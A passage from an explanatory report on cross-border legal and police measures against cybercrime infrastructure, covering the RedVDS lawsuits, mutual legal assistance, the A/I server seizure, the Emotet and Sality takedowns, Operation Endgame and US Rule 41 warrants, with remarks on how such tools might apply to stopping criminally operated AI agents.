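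The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Canadian court decided that a judge could order worldwide removal. The EU court decided that a particular privacy law did not require it, but left national authorities free to order it after weighing the competing rights. Nine days later, in a case against Facebook, the EU court held that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering the worldwide removal of defamatory posts.

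A worldwide order is much easier to defend when most countries already ban the conduct. Stealing passwords is a crime almost everywhere, so an order to cut off an AI agent that steals them should cause little conflict, while an order against an agent that publishes political material could cause a lot.

### RedVDS: suing in two countries

In January 2026 Microsoft announced lawsuits in Florida and the United Kingdom against RedVDS, a service that rented virtual computers to criminals for as little as $24 a month. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* calls the UK case the first major legal action outside the United States by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit. Customers mostly used the machines to break into email accounts, wait for mention of a large payment and send false bank details. Some used AI tools to write the emails or imitate faces and voices.

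H2-Pharma, a drug company in Alabama, lost more than $7.3 million this way, and a Florida condominium association lost nearly $500,000. Both joined Microsoft as plaintiffs in the American case. In its January announcement, Microsoft (2026) put reported losses in the United States at roughly $40 million since March 2025. The following month, it published an estimate of more than $66 million worldwide since 2019. The number of break-ins is less clear. In the January announcement, Microsoft counted 191,000 compromised organisations, but The Record's *Microsoft disrupts RedVDS cybercrime platform behind $40 million in scam losses* quotes the company as counting 191,000 email accounts at more than 130,000 organisations. The second count is more specific and probably correct.

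RedVDS had no data centres of its own. It rented servers from hosting companies in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. Renting in these countries also let its customers attack from addresses close to their victims. Its operators gave a business address in the Bahamas that belonged to a demolished university building. They copied one pirated installation of Windows onto many servers, which gave Microsoft grounds to sue. The copies all had the same computer ID, so Microsoft could link thousands of attacks to RedVDS.

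Microsoft needed a British order because a UK-based company hosted infrastructure that RedVDS used. According to Computer Weekly, more than 7,500 of the victims were also in the United Kingdom, so the British courts had a reason to take an interest in the case.

Accounts differ on what each court did. According to Microsoft's *RedVDS and the Invisible Infrastructure of Modern Cybercrime* (2026), the company asked the American court for permission to seize redvds.com and redvds.pro, where customers bought and managed their machines, and the British case helped it obtain information about the operators and customers. *Fraud as a service*, an article by Walsh, Mercer and Bugg of the London law firm Stewarts, attributes the seizure of two domains to the British case, but it was written before details of that case were public. Microsoft's version is more convincing because the company was a party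 to both cases and the .com registry is American.

A Norwich Pharmacal order is an established way to get this kind of information through the English courts. It requires a business mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose who was responsible. Tomlinson and Caddick (2010) describe applications against internet providers based in England as usually straightforward. The providers rarely contest them, but want a court order before they reveal a customer's details. Microsoft may have used a Norwich Pharmacal order against RedVDS's host.

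Prosecutors in Frankfurt and police from the German state of Brandenburg seized the marketplace's server, which was not taken through either lawsuit. Europol helped target the wider network of servers and payment systems.

That still left criminals with working virtual computers at ordinary hosting companies. The machines ran pirated copies of Windows, which allowed Microsoft to send those companies notices through its Statutory Automated Disruption program. Microsoft reports that 95% of the machines were down within a week of the American lawsuit. If that figure is right, most of them went offline without a court order in any country.

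### Asking another state for help

Mutual legal assistance is for police and prosecutors, so a company like Microsoft cannot use it for its own lawsuit. A prosecutor writes a request describing the suspected crime, the evidence wanted and why that evidence is believed to be in the other country. The prosecutor sends the request to a central authority, usually an office in the justice ministry, which checks it and forwards it to its counterpart abroad.

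The counterpart decides whether the treaty and its own law allow it to help. Many treaties let a state refuse if the offence is political or if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. If the counterpart agrees, a local prosecutor gets whatever order local law requires, and the police or the company holding the evidence carry it out. The evidence then goes back the same way.

A 2004 case shows how this can go wrong. Italian authorities wanted log files from the servers of Indymedia, a network of activist news sites. The hosting company, Rackspace, was based in Texas but kept the servers in England. Court documents published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation show that a US Attorney put the Italian request to a federal court on 30 July. Under the American procedure, the court ordinarily appoints a federal prosecutor as "commissioner", who can issue a subpoena. Rackspace received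 the subpoena on or around 7 October.

The subpoena covered only logs about particular web pages, but Rackspace handed over the hardware the same day, which turned a request for data into a shutdown. RCFP's *Indymedia servers returned after FBI helped shut down media group* cites a report that this affected websites in 17 countries. Italy got its evidence by asking the United States, which obtained it through Rackspace, an American company that controlled the machines in England.

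The handover came ten weeks after the American application, not counting the time the request had taken to reach Texas. That was still fairly quick. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil a foreign request for electronic records. In 2014 a Council of Europe committee found that six to 24 months was normal among members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime. These estimates are old, but such delays are a large part of why governments have since negotiated new rules.

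A process that takes months is too slow to stop an AI agent during an attack, but it can still secure evidence for a later arrest if the evidence survives. The Budapest Convention helps preserve that evidence. Its members must keep contact points open around the clock, and they can ask one another to have a provider preserve data for at least 60 days to allow time for a formal request.

### New rules for data, few for switching off

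Three recent agreements are meant to speed this up. The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in May 2022, lets authorities in one member country directly ask a registrar in another who holds a domain name. They can also order a provider there to identify a subscriber, though the provider's government may require them to notify it. The protocol also adds a faster procedure for emergencies. It needs five ratifications to take effect. In mid-2025 it had two, from Serbia and Japan, so it may still not have been in force in late 2026.

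The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. A judge or prosecutor in one member state can send a production order straight to a provider's office or legal representative in another, and the provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers registries, registrars and hosting companies, including those from outside the EU that serve European customers, which must name someone to receive the orders. For the most sensitive data, such as the content of messages, the authorities usually must also notify the provider's host country, which can object.

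The UN convention against cybercrime could reach the most countries, including some that never joined the Budapest Convention. Members would have to help one another collect electronic evidence for any crime punishable by at least four years in prison. Human rights groups object that some governments would use this against critics. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The UN's convention on organised crime took about two and a half years to get that many, so the cybercrime convention was almost certainly not in force in late 2026.

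All three mainly concern data. A French prosecutor can now ask a German hosting company directly for the records of an agent's operator, but cannot use the same order to make the company switch off the agent's server. For that, the prosecutor still needs German authorities to act under German law. The original Budapest Convention requires members to give their own police the power to seize computers and make data on them inaccessible, and the UN convention provides for seizing equipment that criminals have used. Under both, a state that wants equipment in another country seized has to ask the authorities there to do it.

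The EU has gone further for terrorist content. Since 2022, an authority in one member state has been able to order a host in another to remove such content within an hour, and the host's own country has 72 hours to check whether the order is lawful. This could be a useful model for harmful AI agents, although deciding whether to stop a program running for a business is harder than judging a video. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop.

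### The Autistici/Inventati server

Autistici/Inventati (A/I) was an Italian volunteer collective that had provided email and web hosting to activists, journalists and civil society groups since 2001. On 26 August 2026 the US Treasury put it on a terrorism sanctions list, alleging that its services supported violent antifascist groups.

The sanctions led A/I to close within eleven days. According to CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request*, the American registry for .org suspended A/I's domain name and financial companies restricted its accounts. On 6 September the volunteers announced that they were closing, which affected about 10,000 blogs, 1,500 websites, 16,000 email accounts and 5,500 mailing lists. They feared that staying open would put donors and users at risk, de Koning (2026) reported in *Amsterdam police seize server belonging to leftist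 internet service provider A/I* for the Dutch newspaper NRC.

On 13 October police in Amsterdam took one of A/I's servers from a data centre to get its data. The seizure didn't shut anything down, because A/I had already closed and wiped its machines elsewhere in Europe. Police said they would send a copy of the contents to the United States and return the hardware. A person involved with A/I told de Koning that the server was encrypted and held nothing that could cause trouble for users.

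The police acted on an American request for mutual legal assistance. Vrij Nederland's *Hoe onze politie handlanger werd van Trump* (2026) identifies the legal basis as a treaty that the United States and the Netherlands signed in June 1981, and notes that neither the Netherlands nor Italy suspected A/I of any crime. The date of the request is not public. If the request came after the sanctions, Dutch authorities carried it out in less than seven weeks, which is fast for such requests.

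The speed would be reassuring if someone had examined the request properly. A police spokesperson told de Koning, "You simply carry that out," which may only mean that the police leave the legal assessment to prosecutors. But the prosecution service had made no official statement by 16 October, according to *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government* (Gore-Langton, 2026), so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had considered refusing because the case was political.

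The Dutch Cloud Community, a trade association, demanded to know why the police had agreed. Barbara Kathmann, an opposition MP, said the seizure "sets a dangerous precedent". EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected more broadly to the sanctions, which the United States had imposed without any judicial process. It wants European banks, registrars and hosts to ignore foreign sanctions that have no force in European law. It also wants the EU to extend its Blocking Statute, which protects European businesses from certain foreign sanctions, to non-profits and the companies they rely on. This might have kept A/I's bank account open, but it would not have saved the .org name, because the .org registry is American and must obey American sanctions whatever European law requires.

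On 16 October two other MPs, Teunissen and Dobbe, sent the justice minister written questions about the seizure (*De inbeslagname van een server door de Amsterdamse politie*, 2026). Three weeks later the minister, Van Weel, told parliament that he could not answer in the usual time because he was still missing information (*Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden Teunissen en Dobbe over de inbeslagname*, 2026). On 9 November Beckerman proposed an inquiry into whether Dutch authorities review foreign requests critically enough (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). A stricter review would give services like A/I some protection, but it would also slow requests against ordinary criminals, which often take months already.

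## Emotet and Operation Endgame: police acting in several countries at once

Formal requests between states often take months, and a botnet's operators can replace lost servers much faster. A takedown that moved from one country to the next would give them time to recover. In January 2021, police and prosecutors in eight countries avoided this by preparing their court orders and requests beforehand and acting against Emotet on the same day. Europol, the EU's police agency, called Emotet the world's most dangerous malware.

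### What Emotet did and sold

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details. Its operators later began selling access to the computers they had infected. Customers used that access to install their own malware, including the ransomware Ryuk and TrickBot, which stole financial data. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how an automated system sent victims emails disguised as invoices, shipping notices or information about COVID-19. The emails carried or linked to Word documents containing small programs called macros. If the reader allowed the macros to run, they installed Emotet, which then spread to other computers on the same network.

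The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks in 2017 and caused more than $1.4 million in losses. BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) puts the damage in Germany at no less than €14.5 million.

### Several hundred servers in tiers

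Emotet's operators used several hundred servers around the world and, according to iTnews' *Police take over global Emotet infrastructure*, ran three separate botnets. Some servers spread the malware, and many of these were ordinary websites that the operators had broken into, apparently without their owners' knowledge. Other servers controlled the infected computers and were arranged in tiers. An infected computer contacted a Tier 1 server, which relayed its traffic towards the Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers behind it. The computer never needed the addresses of the higher-tier servers, so they took much more work to find.

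Bertram, a prosecutor at Frankfurt's central office for cybercrime, described the German investigation in *Gefangen im Netz* (2022). The Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, received a tip about a server in Brazil that was delivering malware connected with Emotet. Anyone could read the server's logs, and investigators used them to find a machine in Germany. Bertram's office took over the case and monitored that machine, but it was a dead end. The BKA found better leads by analysing the malware, and investigators then intercepted the traffic of many more servers.

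Dutch investigators had a large advantage because two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands. A new Dutch law let police hack into suspects' computers, and they used it to enter and study Emotet's servers. The British National Crime Agency traced the group's money.

Investigators had to seize all the tiers at once. Each infected computer had a list of Tier 1 addresses and tried them in turn until one responded. If police had missed a few, the computer would eventually have reached one of those, and the operators could have sent it a new list. If police had seized only the higher tiers, the operators could have connected the relays to replacement servers. The Dutch prosecution service, Openbaar Ministerie, reported in *International police operation LadyBird* (2021) that investigators had found backup files on some servers, which could have allowed the operators to resume fairly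 quickly.

### The takedown on 26 January 2021

Four EU countries (Germany, the Netherlands, France and Lithuania) took part, along with Britain, Ukraine, the United States and Canada. According to the American account, Sweden also helped.

Emotet's control network used only numerical addresses, which kept changing, so there was no domain registry that a court could order to act. Bertram says that German prosecutors dealt with this through a "hybrid" court order, which combined seizure with technical measures to redirect traffic and covered systems that investigators had not yet discovered. Her office also sent requests for mutual legal assistance to the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania. It drafted each request with colleagues in the receiving country because police powers differed between countries.

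Police seized many of the Tier 1 controllers, but Emotet's operators still held some. According to SC Media, the security company Team Cymru and a group of volunteer researchers called Cryptolaemus identified the remaining ones and told network operators, who helped block them. Infected computers then moved down their lists of controllers until they reached a police server. Team Cymru saw the number of working Tier 1 controllers fall from over 100 to zero very quickly. Because the blocking was voluntary, it did not require another foreign court order.

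Estimates of Emotet's size vary widely. Foreign police working with the FBI identified the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. After the takedown, a little over 50,000 systems connected to the police servers. The first figure covers more than nine months and probably includes many machines that owners had cleaned before the takedown, so the second is a better estimate of how many machines police controlled.

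In Ukraine, police questioned one suspect and two witnesses and searched premises linked to them. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Ukrainian police identified two citizens who had taken part in the scheme. Most of the group's members were still unknown or free.

### The uninstaller and German law

Emotet regularly checked its servers for updates, and police used this to disable it. They replaced the malware on servers in the Netherlands with a file of their own, and infected computers downloaded it automatically. Germany's BKA took responsibility for the measure. The file made the computers contact a police server, so Emotet's operators could no longer reach them. It did not remove TrickBot or other malware that Emotet had already installed.

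The file also contained an uninstaller that waited until 25 April 2021. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who examined the file for the security company Malwarebytes, found that the uninstaller deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that restarted Emotet, tried and failed to move the program to a temporary folder, and stopped running. This left the inactive program on the disk. The three-month delay was probably useful to companies, because an Emotet infection was a warning to look for other malware. In the meantime, police passed the addresses of infected systems to national computer emergency teams, which could alert the owners through their internet providers.

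It was less clear whether German law allowed any of this. The BKA relied on criminal procedure law, which lets investigators seize evidence. In the statement quoted in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the BKA said it needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and let users clean them up. According to Bertram, prosecutors also relied on an *Annexkompetenz*, an implied power to take the steps that an authorised measure requires.

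Critics in Germany welcomed the result but argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers, and called for a legal review. They have a good point about the uninstaller. Redirecting a computer to a police server produces evidence of the infection, but switching off the malware three months later mainly prevents further harm, which German law treats as a separate police task that needs its own legal basis. Since 2008 the Constitutional Court has also recognised a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer, which makes it hard to justify secret changes under a general power to seize evidence. However, police could hardly have asked the owners of 50,000 systems for consent first, and according to the American account, the operation touched only what Emotet's operators had installed.

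The file also ran on computers in countries that took no part in the operation. The Justice Department was careful to note that foreign police had replaced the malware on servers in their own territory. American agents therefore did not replace it themselves, which mattered because US law has its own rules on altering victims' machines.

In June 2026 the German government introduced a bill to give police an explicit power to act against dangerous systems. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026) would let the BKA and the Federal Police ban the operation of such a system, redirect or block its traffic, and read, delete or change dangerous data on it. The Federal Police could enter a private computer without the owner's consent in a way that lets them collect data only if they had a court order and there was an urgent danger, such as a threat to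 many people's computers. In an emergency senior officers could issue the order themselves, but it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days. Police would have to limit changes to dangerous data as far as possible and reverse them afterwards where they could.

In the Left Party motion *Gegen die Einführung von Hackbacks und offensiver Cyberabwehr*, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues objected that the bill went beyond what the constitution permits. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, warned that attackers leave false trails, so police could strike a bystander's system. The bill accepts some of this risk by letting police act even where they unavoidably affect third parties. The Bundestag passed it on 12 November 2026 with the votes of the governing parties, according to *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz* (2026), and dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen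 Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reports that the upper house has also approved it. The new law does not settle whether the 2021 operation was lawful, but it would give a similar operation a much firmer legal basis.

### Emotet returns through TrickBot

On the evening of 14 November 2021, computers infected with TrickBot tried to download a new program. Analysts at the German security company G DATA, writing on cyber.wtf (2021), identified it as Emotet. It had been compiled about 36 minutes before they first saw it. It encrypted its traffic differently from the old version, but its code and behaviour were otherwise very similar, and it came with a list of 20 control servers. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports that Emotet was sending infected emails again by the next day.

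The takedown had kept Emotet offline for more than nine months. G DATA's *Announcement of 17. November 2021* (2021) concluded that police had apparently destroyed the old botnet for good, so the operators had to find new infected computers. They got them through the TrickBot botnet, whose operators had once bought access from Emotet. TrickBot was available because it had survived its own takedown. Microsoft claimed to have taken it down in October 2020, but it was back by the following July (SiliconANGLE, 2021).

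Police had taken Emotet's servers and the machines it had infected, but at least some of the people behind it were still free and had the skills and contacts to start again. When European authorities moved against five other malware families in 2024, they found that Emotet's former operators had helped to create those too. An AI agent's operator who lost a server and an account could similarly start again, and would probably need much less than nine months, because renting replacements is easier than infecting thousands of computers.

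### What Europol and Eurojust can and cannot order

Neither Europol nor Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, could have ordered the Emotet takedown. Under the EU treaties, only national authorities may use coercive measures in Europol's operations, so its staff cannot arrest a suspect, search a house or order a hosting company to switch off a server. Europol can ask a member state to open an investigation, but the state can refuse.

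Europol helps police forces by passing intelligence between them, comparing their findings, tracing cryptocurrency and providing forensic support. From this, a Danish investigator can learn that a server in a Danish case also appears in a French one. Europol isn't responsible for everything its partners do. When the BKA's uninstaller ran in April 2021, a Europol spokesperson told SearchSecurity that the agency was not involved.

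Eurojust deals with the legal side. Police can share an IP address informally, but a court in another country may not accept it as evidence unless they obtained and transferred it properly. Eurojust's *Tackling 'Cybercrime as a Service'* describes making shared information admissible as the most important part of judicial cooperation. The agency helps national prosecutors prepare European Arrest Warrants, requests to countries outside the EU, and European Investigation Orders, which let authorities in one member state ask those in another to gather evidence. During an operation, it can run a coordination centre where prosecutors from each country deal with problems as they come up. Eurojust can ask a national authority to prosecute someone but cannot force it to.

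Some cases need closer cooperation than this. In a joint investigation team, authorities from two or more countries agree to investigate a case together for a limited time. Members can share evidence directly, without a formal request for each item. If they need a search in a participating country, the members from that country arrange it under their own law. Eurojust can help set up and pay for a team, and countries outside the EU can join. The team has no powers beyond those of its members. If a server is in a country that has not joined, the team still needs that country's help.

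### Operation Endgame: repeated strikes

Operation Endgame grew out of the Emotet investigation. Its participants, mostly from the same countries, plan for criminals to return and so strike the criminals' infrastructure repeatedly. They concentrate on the malware that first gets criminals into a computer, because ransomware groups and other buyers depend on it.

Operation Endgame first acted in May 2024, against IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee and TrickBot. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) says investigators used sinkholes and got into the operators' systems. Police made three arrests in Ukraine and one in Armenia, according to Corder's *Massive ransomware network taken down by 'Endgame' international police operation* (2024), and Europol added eight suspects wanted by Germany to its most-wanted list. Europol also announced that the operation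 would continue.

A year later, the same coalition, now joined by Canada, targeted seven malware families, some of them successors to malware from the first round. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that investigators identified 37 suspects. The November 2025 operation targeted Rhadamanthys, which stole passwords and other data; VenomRAT, which let criminals control computers remotely; and the Elysium botnet. Greek police had arrested VenomRAT's main suspect on 3 November, a week before the servers went down, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame 3* (2025). Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) reports that investigators found login data for more than 100,000 cryptocurrency wallets that the thieves had not yet emptied.

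The June 2026 police operation targeted SocGholish, which tricks people with fake browser updates, and Amadey and StealC, the two programs in Microsoft's Florida lawsuit. Microsoft obtained its restraining order four days before the police action week began, and asked the court to unseal the case the day before Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) announced the results. A private civil case and a criminal operation can evidently run on the same schedule, and *Operation Endgame*, from the Dutch police (Politie), names Microsoft as a partner. The Dutch police found more than 24 million login credentials from 384,000 computers on the seized servers.

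The table gives Eurojust's totals for each strike.

| Strike | Servers | Domains | Arrests | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | 4 | No seizure announced; one suspect had earned at least €69 million |
| May 2025 | More than 300 | 650 | None announced; 20 arrest warrants | €3.5 million seized |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | 1 | No seizure announced |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | None announced | No seizure announced |

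The May 2025 seizure brought Endgame's total to €21.2 million in cryptocurrency, so €17.7 million must have come from earlier actions. That total is less than a third of what the suspect in the first row had earned. The server and domain counts are a poor measure of success, because servers are easy to replace and some malware barely uses domains.

Bumblebee and TrickBot were targets in both May 2024 and May 2025. Qakbot, another target in 2025, had already been taken down in August 2023, as described in NL Times' *International operation dismantles Qakbot malware* (2023). For TrickBot, the 2025 takedown was at least the third, counting Microsoft's. Repeating a takedown within a year suggests that the first did not last, but the campaign allows for this. Each round forces the operators to rebuild and gives police new data about them and their customers.

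The coalition also tries to make criminals nervous by publishing suspects' names and photographs and, in November 2025, by posting an AI-generated video on its website that mocked the people behind Rhadamanthys. Alon Gal, who runs the security company Hudson Rock, told heise online that such criminals "have a high tolerance for risk" and that publicity does not discourage them. The five arrests announced over the four strikes suggest that most of them are unlikely to be arrested while they stay in their home countries, though those who travel may still be arrested on a warrant.

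### Preparation time and what can be ready in advance

The Emotet takedown took a long time to prepare. The National Crime Agency and its partners spent nearly two years mapping the network, according to WiredGov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). The Dutch opened their investigation 18 months before the takedown and had been in close contact with the other countries for about a year. Endgame's first strike came more than three years after the Emotet takedown, and Eurojust held five coordination meetings for the strike. The next three strikes followed at intervals of about twelve, six and seven months. The coalition probably got faster once its members knew one another, but it was working on several targets at a time, so the intervals do not show how long each strike took to prepare.

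Investigators cannot do all of this before an emergency, because they cannot map the servers of a botnet that does not exist yet, and a judge needs evidence about a particular target. An AI agent that breaks into a company in an afternoon would finish long before an investigation like the one into Emotet could identify everything the agent used.

Much of the legal and organisational work does not depend on the target. Prosecutors could establish in advance what each country's law allows, such as whether its police may hack into a server or change software on a victim's computer. They could also agree on standard wording for requests and keep technical experts and judges on call. Endgame already does some of this. In November 2025 Eurojust sent an expert to handle urgent judicial requests on the spot, and for the June 2026 strike it set up a channel for prosecutors to follow up.

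Authorities can also get some orders in advance, once there is a suspect. In May 2024, they already had legal permission to seize the €69 million suspect's cryptocurrency as soon as they could. The German order in the Emotet case, which covered systems nobody had found yet, is probably the more useful model for AI agents. An agent can move to a new rented server within minutes, and police with such an order would not have to go back to the judge each time. But they would need to be sure that the new server was the agent's, because a mistake could cut off another customer before any court had looked at the evidence.

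## Sality: taking down a network with no central server

Emotet's tiers of servers were hard to map, but once police controlled all of them, its operators could no longer reach the infected computers. A peer-to-peer botnet doesn't rely on central servers. Its operator can give a new instruction to a few infected machines, which pass it on to the rest.

Each machine keeps a peer list, which holds the addresses of some other infected machines, and regularly contacts them for updates. *SoK*, a 2013 study of such botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, treats the network as a graph in which each peer list is a set of arrows leading out of one machine. Removing a machine removes a few arrows, but instructions still travel by other routes. Some of these botnets also use servers, for example to collect stolen passwords. Shutting down those servers or seizing their domain names usually achieves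 little, because the operator can use the peer network to send the machines to new ones.

However, each infected machine has to communicate with others it can't verify. A secure identity check would need a central authority that every machine trusts, which the design is meant to avoid. A defender who has worked out the protocol, the rules for exchanging messages, can therefore pose as an infected machine. In peer-to-peer sinkholing, defenders use that position to replace the addresses on the peer lists with their own server's address.

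### Twenty-three years of Sality

Sality appeared in 2003 as a virus that infected program files and spread when people copied them between computers. A peer-to-peer version followed in early 2008. Infected machines sent each other web addresses for downloading more malware, which let the operator use the machines to steal passwords, send spam or flood websites with traffic.

For about the last eight years, Sality mainly distributed EggJagger, a program that watches the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaces them with the thief's own. The security company CrowdStrike estimates that this earned at least $150,000 (Martin 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). That is under $20,000 a year, enough for one criminal with low costs, though other malware may have brought in more. CrowdStrike believes the group works from Bashkortostan, a region of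 Russia. The authorities have not publicly identified the operator or announced any arrests.

Sality had about a million machines at its peak and far fewer by August 2026. Kapko reports more than 11 million infected devices, but *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes that figure to Europol as a count of IP addresses over the botnet's lifetime. One computer can use many addresses, so this count can be much higher than the number of infected machines.

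Sality's design probably explains only part of its long life. Rossow and colleagues found that ZeroAccess, another long-lived peer-to-peer botnet, was fairly easy to sinkhole in principle, so some botnets may last mostly because nobody puts in the work to stop them.

### The operation of 31 August 2026

Sality was harder to sinkhole than ZeroAccess because its machines kept a reputation score for each peer. Every 40 minutes, a machine checked whether the peers on its list were online. It raised the scores of those that answered and eventually dropped those that repeatedly failed to answer. A newcomer could not easily displace a peer with a long record. Tillmann Werner, one of Rossow's co-authors and a researcher at CrowdStrike, told Reuters that Sality was the most complex botnet takeover the company had conducted.

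CrowdStrike interfered with the reputation system's checks so that infected machines discarded their genuine peers, then filled the empty peer lists with sinkhole addresses. The machines continued to request instructions but could reach only the defenders' servers. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes the effect on the operator: "infected machines simply disappear."

The company did this on Monday 31 August, and the authorities announced it the next day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American agencies seized Sality-linked domains in the United States while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe. Infected machines could otherwise have used those domains to fetch new malware. The timing mattered because Rossow and colleagues had shown that several peer-to-peer botnets could recover from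 an initially successful attack through a backup channel of this kind. CrowdStrike had taken the same approach in May against Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers. Its *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how it worked with Google and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation to cut all four of the botnet's control channels at once.

Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly coordination calls in the last few weeks. Nine years was a long effort against a botnet that had earned so little, but its ability to install any software on thousands of computers made it worth more to a ransomware group than its past income suggests.

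CrowdStrike first reported cutting off more than 15,000 machines. By 4 September, the company's page listed more than 33,000, according to Smith in *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup*. The increase may be due to computers that were switched off on the first day.

All of those machines were still infected. Malware that Sality had already installed stayed active, so EggJagger could presumably keep redirecting payments to the thief. Infected program files could also spread the virus through shared folders and USB sticks. Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to find the owners and help them clean up their machines.

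CrowdStrike calls the botnet irrecoverable, while Martin says it is unclear whether the operator will try to rebuild. Both may be right, because an operator who has permanently lost these machines can still infect others.

### From Coreflood to remote warrants

Peer-to-peer sinkholing changes data on victims' computers, many of them abroad, without their owners' consent, whereas a registry that redirects a domain name changes its own records. In its announcement, the Justice Department credited CrowdStrike with leading this step and mentioned no warrant for it, although the government had sought a judge's permission first in several earlier operations. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids deliberately damaging data on someone else's computer without authorisation, and a peer list is arguably such data, even if the computer's owner has no use for it. The act exempts lawfully authorised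 law enforcement activity, which may cover a company working alongside the FBI.

The first was against Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords and had infected more than two million computers. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued 13 Doe defendants in Connecticut and seized five control servers and 29 domain names. It also sought and received a new kind of authority, a temporary restraining order that let the government run a substitute server, which answered infected computers in the United States with a command to stop Coreflood.

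The command stopped Coreflood without deleting it, so the program started again whenever the computer restarted, contacted the substitute server and received the command again. But its operators could no longer update it, so antivirus companies had time to add detection for the latest version. Within about ten days, requests from infected American computers fell by almost 90%. The FBI removed Coreflood only from computers whose identified owners had agreed in writing.

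The Coreflood order came from a civil case about fraud and illegal wiretapping. A search warrant would have been harder to get, because Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let a magistrate judge authorise searches only within the judge's own district, and a botnet may have victims in all 94 federal districts. In 2013 a magistrate in Texas refused the FBI a warrant to hack a suspect's computer, partly because nobody knew where the computer was.

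Since 1 December 2016, an amendment has let a judge in a district connected with the crime authorise remote searches outside that district in two situations. The first is when someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location. The second, written with botnets in mind, is when investigators are looking into unlawful damage to computers in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, but they can do so after the search.

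The Justice Department used the new rule within months, in the operation against Peter Levashov and his peer-to-peer botnet, Kelihos. It obtained a Rule 41 warrant as well as the civil order. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* says the takedown used "peer list poisoning" on a botnet of 50,000 to 75,000 machines. A judge had therefore approved essentially the same technique nine years before the Sality operation.

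Deleting malware goes further than redirecting it. Rule 41 provides for searching, seizing and copying but does not mention deletion. In 2021 a Texas judge nevertheless let the FBI delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of American email servers after copying the back doors as evidence. In August 2023 the FBI deleted the Qakbot malware from victims' computers, also under a court order.

The latest case is Gootloader, malware that criminals spread through hacked WordPress websites. The FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) explains that the criminals targeted lawyers by making the hacked pages appear in searches for obscure legal phrases. Visitors who downloaded what looked like a document infected their computers, and the criminals sold access to those computers to ransomware groups. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader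 Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) links Gootloader to attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million.

On 12 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers "with court authorization". The announcement does not name the rule behind the warrants, but it was probably Rule 41. The removal was part of a new Endgame operation. *DOJ* (Greig, 2026) reports that the operation disrupted 235 servers and 257 domains used by three kinds of malware.

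The FBI had identified more than 1,000 infected WordPress sites by October. One server can host several sites, so this figure is not directly comparable with a count of servers, but the clean-up probably missed many of the sites. Gootloader's administrator also used stolen passwords to get in, and those could still work after the malware was deleted. Larger clean-ups are possible, as the FBI credits Endgame's action against SocGholish in June with cleaning 14,971 WordPress sites.

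### Privacy and sovereignty

Civil liberties groups, Google and Senator Ron Wyden opposed the change to Rule 41. They objected that one judge could now authorise the government to hack a vast number of computers, most of them belonging to people who had already been hacked. Owners might learn of the search late or never, and so be unable to challenge it. The critics also thought Congress should decide whether to grant such a power, but the change took effect because Congress did not block it.

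The Justice Department replied that the amendment only settles which judge can hear the request. It said investigators still need probable cause and a specific description of what they want to search, and that asking dozens of judges for identical warrants would protect nobody. This is a good answer on where to apply but a weaker one on notice, because a warrant can cover thousands of people who do not know about it and must rely on the judge to protect them. Limiting the warrant to the malware's own files and network addresses solves much of this problem, and a judge can check for that limit.

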